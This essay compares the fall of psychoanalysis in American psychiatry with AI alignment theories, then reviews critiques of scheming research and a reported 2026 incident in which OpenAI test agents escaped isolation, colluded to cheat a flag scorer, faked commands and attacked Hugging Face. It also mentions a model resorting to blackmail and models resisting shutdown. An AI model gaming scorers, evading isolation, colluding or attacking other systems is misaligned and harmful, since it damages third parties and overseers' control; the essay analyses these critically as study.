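People who say that outside forces displaced psychoanalysis often confuse groups outside psychiatry with psychiatrists who challenged the analysts. The outside groups included insurers, senators, psychologists, patients' families, activists and drug companies. Robins, Spitzer, Klerman and May were psychiatrists working in a profession that analysts led. Spitzer and Beck had trained as analysts, and Spitzer owed his job on the manual partly to another analyst, Marmor.

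Aetna had financial reasons to limit its coverage of psychoanalysis whether or not Freud was right. Robins, by contrast, was applying a scientific standard when he asked Spitzer what evidence supported each proposed addition to a set of criteria, and the psychoanalytic account of neurosis could not meet that standard. This did not show that the account was false, but because experts set it aside for lack of proper support, outside forces alone do not explain its decline.

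The psychiatrists themselves wanted grants, the respect of other doctors, and something to sell that psychologists could not. Samuel Guze, one of the St. Louis psychiatrists, recalled his group realising that people around the country wanted something different and were looking for somewhere to take the lead. The same ideas had had little effect in the 1960s, when talks on diagnosis drew almost no audience. Psychiatrists produced the alternative to psychoanalysis, and it spread once people outside the profession also had reasons to want it.

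### France and Argentina

French psychiatrists had chlorpromazine by 1952, two years before the FDA approved it. But psychoanalysis gained ground in France in the following decades, especially in child psychiatry. This is good evidence that effective drugs alone don't drive out psychoanalysis.

Several of the American pressures were weaker in France. Public health insurance paid for visits to psychiatrists, with no limit comparable to Aetna's twenty visits. French child psychiatrists had their own classification from the late 1980s, which kept autism among the psychoses, so DSM-III did not determine what their students learned. No general rule required French analysts to be physicians. Many university psychology departments taught psychoanalysis, so psychologists, who were the analysts' rivals in America, were often their allies in France.

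Analysts in France also had political support. In 2004 INSERM, the national institute for medical research, published a review that found more evidence for cognitive-behaviour therapy than for psychodynamic therapy. Analysts protested, and in 2005 the health minister, Philippe Douste-Blazy, had the review removed from the ministry's website. Dorothy Bishop and Joel Swendsen argued in 2020 that political and academic networks still protected French psychoanalysis from criticism.

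The fight over autism shows what happened when psychoanalysts faced some of the missing pressures. In the 1950s and 1960s American analysts, most famously Bruno Bettelheim, blamed autism on cold mothers, much as Fromm-Reichmann's followers blamed mothers for schizophrenia. Bernard Rimland, a psychologist with an autistic son, attacked the theory in a 1964 book and founded a national society for families the next year. The psychoanalytic approach to autism began to decline in America in the 1970s. In France it remained common for decades more, although parents complained that doctors blamed them and that their children were missing out on education and behavioural treatment.

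In March 2012 the Haute Autorité de Santé, the French health authority, recommended behavioural and developmental methods for autistic children. It declined to endorse psychoanalytic approaches because there were no data on their effectiveness and experts disagreed about them, but it did not claim to have shown that they fail. It was firmer about "packing", in which staff wrap a child in cold, wet sheets, and opposed its use outside research. The government's 2013 autism plan told institutions to follow the guidance, and the 2018 national strategy again made it the basis of policy. The drugs had already been available for sixty years by 2012. The change came when angry parents found a public body that could turn a lack of evidence into official advice.

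Psychologists sustained psychoanalysis in Argentina. The University of Buenos Aires created a psychology degree in 1957, and analysts taught many of its courses. The official psychoanalytic association wanted doctors, so graduates who could not join studied Freud, and later the French analyst Jacques Lacan, in private groups. Argentina came to have more psychologists per head than almost any other country, and psychoanalysis remained common among them. In the United States, by contrast, psychologists had responded to exclusion by building their own training around research methods. Whether competition from cheaper therapists hurts psychoanalysis therefore depends on what those therapists have learned.

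These comparisons are suggestive at best, because France and Argentina differ from the United States in many ways besides insurance and training, including the prestige that philosophers and writers gave to Freud. The comparisons still count against any explanation that makes the decline an automatic result of drugs or better science.

### What biological psychiatry delivered

Biological psychiatrists had won leadership of the field partly by making promises. On 25 July 1989 President George Bush declared the 1990s the "Decade of the Brain". Researchers hoped that brain scans would soon let a psychiatrist see what was wrong with a patient, as a cardiologist can see a blocked artery. The scans produced many findings, but Harrington writes that they varied from study to study, were hard to replicate, and made almost no difference to how most patients were diagnosed or treated.

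Genetics disappointed people more gradually. In the late 1980s researchers thought they had found a stretch of DNA shared by some 80 per cent of the people with manic depression in an Amish community, but the lead proved false. Psychiatrists then tested "candidate genes", chosen because a theory suggested they might have an effect. *American psychiatry in the new millennium* (Scull, 2021) notes that these did not hold up either. Later studies searched the whole genome and did find risk factors for the major mental illnesses, but the same variants often raise the risk of several disorders, and most people who carry them never become ill. Heston already had good evidence in 1966 that inheritance matters. The genome studies confirm this, but they do not yet help psychiatrists diagnose anyone.

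New drugs were mostly variations on old ones. Antidepressants such as Prozac generally worked no better than their predecessors, but doctors prescribed them far more widely because they caused fewer immediate side effects. *The Place of Psychotherapy in Contemporary Psychiatry* says that newer drugs had not surpassed imipramine, an antidepressant from the 1950s, or clozapine, an antipsychotic discovered in 1960. Many companies eventually left the field. In 2019, however, the FDA approved esketamine, which acts differently from earlier antidepressants, and in 2024 it approved a schizophrenia drug that, unlike older ones, does not work by blocking dopamine.

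Psychiatrists also had a financial stake in the drugs. At the APA's annual meeting in 2008, 273 speakers disclosed 888 consulting contracts with drug companies and 483 contracts to give talks for them. These contracts gave speakers an interest in believing that patients needed the newest drugs, comparable to the interest an analyst in 1960 had in believing that his patients needed more sessions.

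The most damaging criticism came from Thomas Insel, the director of NIMH. In 2013 he announced that the institute would stop basing its research on the DSM, because the manual's categories had held back the search for biological causes. "Biology never read that book," he said. He and the APA's incoming president soon issued a joint statement that the DSM was still the best guide available for clinical diagnosis. But DSM-III had grouped patients by symptoms so that researchers could look for causes, and after thirty years the director of the main public funder of that research thought the groups were wrong.

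After leaving NIMH in 2015, Insel estimated that he had spent about $20 billion there and said he did not think it had reduced suicides or hospital stays, or improved recovery for the tens of millions of Americans with mental illness. This is a harsh test for basic research, which can take decades to help anyone, and suicide rates depend on much that scientists don't control. But his predecessors had asked for the money partly by promising such results.

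### Did one weakly tested framework replace another?

As a theory of causes, biological psychiatry was almost as hard to disprove as psychoanalysis. In 1982 Torrey told families that schizophrenia was definitively a brain disease, and many doctors later told depressed patients that they had a chemical imbalance. Nobody could demonstrate either claim in an individual patient. Supporters of the brain disease theory could also explain away almost any negative result, much as analysts had done in the 1950s. If one gene failed, they could try others, and if a scan showed nothing, they could say the scanner might be too crude.

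The comparison is much less fair when applied to the treatments. Psychiatrists in 1980 had placebo-controlled trials showing that antipsychotic drugs reduced psychosis. A drug could fail in trials, as mepazine did when compared with chlorpromazine. This evidence depended little on whether the dopamine theory of schizophrenia was right. Analysts had no such trials of a full analysis, and they relied on psychoanalytic theory to explain why patients should spend four years on it.

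Biological psychiatrists were also quicker to give up particular claims. When larger studies failed to support the candidate genes, researchers published the failures and largely moved on to other methods. In 2001 David Dunner, a leading researcher on mood disorders, said he was disappointed that no one had found the "bipolar gene" and that he and his colleagues had been naive. Freud abandoned hypotheses too, but he usually replaced them with ones that were harder to test, whereas the geneticists used larger samples, which made their errors easier to detect.

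Clinicians went on using the DSM after Insel rejected it. They still needed its categories to fill in insurance claims, and drug companies still tested their products on patients who met its criteria. These reasons for keeping the manual would apply almost equally well if most of its disorders turned out not to be separate illnesses.

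## Could conceptual frameworks in AI alignment last or fall in the same way?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some alignment researchers rely on conceptual frameworks, which are sets of arguments, reached largely by reasoning, about how very capable systems would behave. These theories are even harder to test than Freud's because they concern machines that do not exist yet.

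Critics have compared such frameworks to theology and to the more obscure kinds of French philosophy, including Lacan's. Nobody seems to have compared them in detail with psychoanalysis as an American institution, so no historian or AI researcher has had a chance to correct the comparison that follows. It uses one framework as its example, and other frameworks might lead to different conclusions.

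### How training might produce the wrong goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have argued about alignment for many years. In 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and use a procedure called gradient descent to change the numbers a little at a time so that the output scores better. The score depends only on what the network does. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals could lead to the same high-scoring behaviour, so the engineers cannot know which of those goals they have created.

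Evolution is their main example. It favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and those ancestors came to like foods that helped them survive. Nobody could easily have predicted from this that people would one day love ice cream. In the same way, a system that engineers train to be helpful might end up pursuing something that only coincided with helpfulness during training, such as users' approval. While the system is weak, the difference hardly matters. If it became much more powerful than people, it would pursue its own goal, and everyone would die as a side effect.

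Yudkowsky and Soares think the hardest part of AI alignment is the gap between "before", when a system is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could if it tried. Engineers can test and correct the system in the first period, but what they learn then has to work on the first try in the second.

### The charge that nobody can test it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made much the same complaint about this argument that Popper had made about Freud's theory. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they had reason to want the argument to fail. They asked what the argument implied about existing systems, and agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a superintelligent machine. They found that the chapter making the main case contained a dialogue between two aliens and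 a story about an invented company, but almost no research.

Barnett and colleagues also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting their theory after the fact. They said the two had not expected language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, or how easily companies would get these models to behave in a friendly way, but had later maintained that the theory was compatible with this all along. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues replied that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They thought the whole approach resembled theology, with its long chains of reasoning about an all-powerful being and its choice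 between salvation and the end of the world.

The cookie comparison is not quite fair. If the colleague knew he would lose his job unless he brought cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of his generosity, and a chatbot's training is more like that situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence in an online appendix. Their six items include a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. They claim such cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so "human drives" explain the cases better. This explanation is no easier to test, because people behave badly in so many ways that it is hard to think of any bad behaviour a theory of human drives would rule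 out.

The rule for weighing a patient's answer applies here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers had a 90 per cent chance of catching AI systems at this sort of misconduct by 2025 if the theory is right, and a 60 per cent chance if it is wrong. Catching them multiplies the odds that the theory is right by 90/60, or 1.5. Finding nothing would have multiplied the odds by 10/40, or 0.25. So anyone who counts the six cases in favour of the theory must accept that finding none would have counted against it, and probably more heavily. On these figures the theory is testable now, but the six cases support it only a little, because people who reject the theory also expected some misconduct.

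### Three replies

One reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI, argued that many of these arguments have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. When researchers produce it in a weaker system, critics dismiss the experiment as a toy.

That complaint is partly fair, but a valid argument can still have false premises. Freud's tally argument was valid, and Grünbaum attacked its premises. Whether training gives a network goals that nobody intended depends on how the software works, and Barnett and colleagues raise a serious objection on this point. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in his lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues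 therefore think training is more like an upbringing than like natural selection. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Another reader on the forum thought it hardly mattered whether the goals were alien, because a single human being who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably out of ordinary selfishness. This argument makes the danger easier to believe in, but it gives up the claim about alien goals that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to defend.

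The second reply is that an end state can be easier to predict than the path to it. A person who cannot guess a chess program's next move can still be sure that he will lose to it. But he is sure because the program has beaten everyone like him before, and there is no such record for a superintelligence. People who forecast the climate of 2100 also say roughly what to expect in 2050, so others can check them along the way. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that people may be unable to predict what systems more intelligent than themselves will do, and point out that nobody could then predict the results of building one. This would count against confident forecasts of disaster as much as those of safety.

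Soares gave the third reply in 2023, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Suppose a country wants to know whether Bob would abuse absolute power, and makes him the pretend dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up. He has never had to choose what to do when he really commands the army. Likewise, an AI system that behaves well in a laboratory may do so because people can still stop it, and it has never had to choose what to do when they can't.

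Even without this problem, if a company runs 10,000 tests and sees no serious misconduct, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, since the usual upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests. If a million similar situations come up in use every day, that rate would mean 300 cases of serious misconduct a day. The calculation assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests, which Soares doubts.

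A commenter answered Soares with the history of the Wright brothers, who built gliders, discovered that much of the published data was wrong, collected their own, and solved steering only once they had a good enough glider. Barnett and colleagues expect the same with AI, because they see no sharp line between "before" and "after". They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not nearly powerful enough to take over the world. If AI systems pass through a long stage like that, engineers will see real misconduct while they can still correct it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long that stage will last, and laboratory tests of present systems can't settle that.

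### Talking apes and scheming machines

Other researchers have tried to get evidence by experiment, and their work has critics too. Some of these experiments study "scheming", which means that an AI system secretly pursues a goal its users would not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and ten colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to talk.

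A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Her trainers were raising her like a child and noted down her most impressive moments. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was at first an enthusiast who hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But when he recorded every exchange and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" used sixteen signs to beg for an orange. After Terrace published this, funders withdrew from the whole field.

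Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the scheming research. In one study, a model gave wrong answers after researchers told it to, which might only show that models follow instructions. In another, researchers reported that models often cheated at chess. One model tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games, but the study's definition of cheating also covered moves that were merely unexpected. In the best-known blackmail experiment, the scenario left the model hardly any other way to reach its goal, so the result is little evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use.

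They suggest a simple control. Researchers often tell a model to pursue a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. The researchers could instead tell it to recommend one dessert and mention that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown result is frightening because of the story around it.

The reviewers did not reject the idea that AI systems might scheme, and they praised the field for publishing its data and code. But they warned of groupthink, because most of the papers they criticised came from a small, tight-knit group of authors who already believed that very powerful AI was near. As far as the reviewers could tell, none of the main studies had passed formal peer review.

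Both fields had an insider who reported an unwelcome result, but the ape researchers gave up much faster than the analysts, whose field survived Wallerstein's account of the Menninger patients. One likely reason is that ape researchers lived on grants, which funders could withdraw, while analysts lived on patients' fees. Another is that Terrace had everything on film. In both respects, alignment researchers are more like the ape researchers than the analysts.

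### The Hugging Face incident

A year later, some AI systems misbehaved in a way no researcher had designed. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack. An agent is a program built around a language model that can run commands and carry out long tasks on its own. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a string of characters called the flag. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

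Two investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, many of them about how to cheat. Within hours they could calculate the flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they wrongly expected an automatic scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained that way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website AI developers use to share models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

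About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained faked commands, all of which were small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records and relied heavily on AI tools to read them, though they say these tools are often unreliable. The records covered only one week in July, but OpenAI has said that agents had used forbidden message boards in training since May.

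Neither of the 2025 theories comes out of this clearly ahead.

| What happened | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated to get a better score | Expected | Expected |
| Hundreds cooperated in attacking another company | Fits, but the theory did not specify it | Not mentioned as a risk |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Fits, if the systems were still too weak to gain by it | Expected |
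| OpenAI found out and shut the main model down | Fits, because this is still "before" | Expected |

In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, or getting a high score by unintended means, as one of the most plausible future risks. They cannot call the cheating a surprise, and Yudkowsky and Soares cannot claim that they alone predicted it. The scale of the cooperation was more awkward for the optimists, who had stressed how rarely AI systems misbehave. The third row should count slightly against the pessimists, but their theory can already explain it.

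People who already had a view mostly kept it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander called the incident a textbook case. He wrote that theorists had expected training on long tasks to give language models goals based on task success, which the models would pursue in unintended ways. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he called it the most ordinary thing to expect. But Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer worried about AI, discussed how the same events would have been received as a story on LessWrong, the website where Yudkowsky's ideas spread. In a post that Platformer quotes, he said readers there would have dismissed the story as too neat. If they would have found the details implausible, the theory can't have predicted them very exactly.

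Others were less alarmed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming, although he said this before METR had reported the faked commands. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, called it more a problem with OpenAI's systems than with alignment. He also objected to an account that described agents as "giddy with excitement", and preferred the style of an air-crash report. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compared the test to crashing a car after removing its seatbelts and airbags. That is a reasonable warning against reading too much into an evaluation, but this test, unlike a crash test, also affected another company's systems.

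### Comparing the two fields

Yudkowsky and Soares explain a chatbot's good behaviour much as Freud explained a patient's "No", which he took as resistance. But analysts seldom had separate evidence of resistance, whereas everyone agrees that companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Soares has also said that researchers would show real understanding of these systems if they could write small programs by hand that do what a trained network does, and could predict odd failures that nobody has yet observed. Psychoanalytic institutes set no such test. However, Soares does not say what result would make him give up the claim that training produces the wrong goals.

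Alignment theorists have nothing like the training analysis. Nobody has to spend years confiding in a senior theorist before publishing, and a doubter can find well-paid work at an AI company. The attack by Barnett and colleagues soon appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the people it criticised could read it and answer. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the same forum, describes how its writer found Yudkowsky convincing in 2022, grew less impressed after getting more involved, and then changed again after the Hugging Face incident. One person's story proves little, but Anna Freud's candidates in London all chose their analyst's school and never changed sides. The tight-knit authorship that Summerfield and colleagues describe is still a weakness, because a small group can share a mistake even when no rule keeps doubters out.

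The closest parallel is how theorists treat a rival method that gets results. Barnett and colleagues say that language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's first and fifth main models, because the company released them, watched for problems and fixed those it found. Soares calls this kind of success superficial because, in his view, an AI that no longer says bad words may still pursue the same goals as before. Psychoanalysts said much the same about chlorpromazine. They were wrong that psychotherapy did the "real work" in schizophrenia, but right that a drug can relieve symptoms without curing the illness. Their mistake therefore doesn't show whether Soares is wrong.

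Funding affects the two fields differently. MIRI is a charity, and presumably most of its donors already take its warnings seriously, so they may be as slow to ask for proof as analysts' patients were. But many alignment researchers work for companies that sell AI systems, and these companies find out quickly when a method fails. This gives researchers more feedback than analysts had, and also makes them dependent on the companies. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000. It also disclosed that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators had affected some of its decisions about editing the report.

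Governments may take on the role that insurers had. Soares worries that governments won't be able to tell real solutions from false ones. One company will report that its system rarely says anything offensive, another will have tests showing that its system can't yet deceive people, and a third will promise to have AI systems monitor one another. An official without a theory of how these systems work has no way to choose among them, and the companies that want to go ahead have money and status. A regulator might settle on a number that is easy to check, such as a pass mark on a standard test, much as Aetna settled on twenty visits.

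So far, outside pressure has helped the alignment theorists more than it has displaced them. Alexander reports that after the incident more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said the company had paused training. These were successes for people who fear powerful AI, but they do not confirm Yudkowsky and Soares's account of how goals form, just as the insurers' demand for DSM-III did not show that its categories were real illnesses.

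The most important difference is that alignment researchers can experiment on what their theories describe, or at least on its early versions. A company can train the same model twice under different conditions, whereas nobody could raise the same child both with and without strict toilet training. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, and searching the data for earlier incidents of the same kind.

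Suppose OpenAI trained copies of the model without the tasks in which cheating had earned a high score. Barnett and colleagues believe people get what they train for, so they should expect the copies to cheat far less. Yudkowsky and Soares believe goals form in ways that are hard to predict from the training, so they should expect some copies to still cheat or develop another unwanted habit. The experiment would test the premise on which the two sides disagree most, and psychoanalysts never had an equivalent. Neither result would settle how a superintelligence would behave.

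### A wrong theory kept, or a useful one lost

A community that expects disaster can read every incident as a step towards it. Alexander writes that when something like the Hugging Face attack happens, Yudkowsky tends to answer that he has imagined this course of events too often for it to affect him. His answer resembles Adler's "thousandfold experience". People who were nearly certain something would happen can reasonably be unsurprised when it does, but each year in which it doesn't happen should reduce their confidence. Barnett and colleagues saw little sign of such a reduction during the years when chatbots mostly behaved well.

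Alexander also answered the economist Tyler Cowen, who was somewhat reassured by the limited damage. Alexander wrote that the first symptom of cancer may be only a mild cough, and that nobody should conclude from it that cancer is harmless. That is correct if we already know the disease is cancer, but if we are unsure, a mild case is some evidence of a milder disease. People whose theory lets no incident, mild or severe, lower their estimate of the danger have stopped learning from incidents. If such a theory is wrong and governments act on it, people could go without useful medicines and inventions for decades.

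The opposite mistake is to drop a theory because its rivals produce better numbers. An AI company can count how often its system insults users or falls for a known trick, and show investors that the number has gone down. It is much harder to report progress on whether the system has goals that no current test would reveal. A young researcher who needs results and access to a company's models has good reason to choose the first kind of problem. After twenty years of such choices, few people might still work on the second, even if nobody had shown that the question was mistaken.

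Psychiatrists who gave up psychotherapy too readily could return to it, and they had failed a limited number of patients. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mistake about a superintelligent system would leave nobody to correct it. That claim is part of the theory in dispute, so it can't prove the theory. But a funder who gave it even a one-in-twenty chance of being true would have a strong reason to keep paying for experiments on how goals form, including those that might show Yudkowsky and Soares to be wrong.
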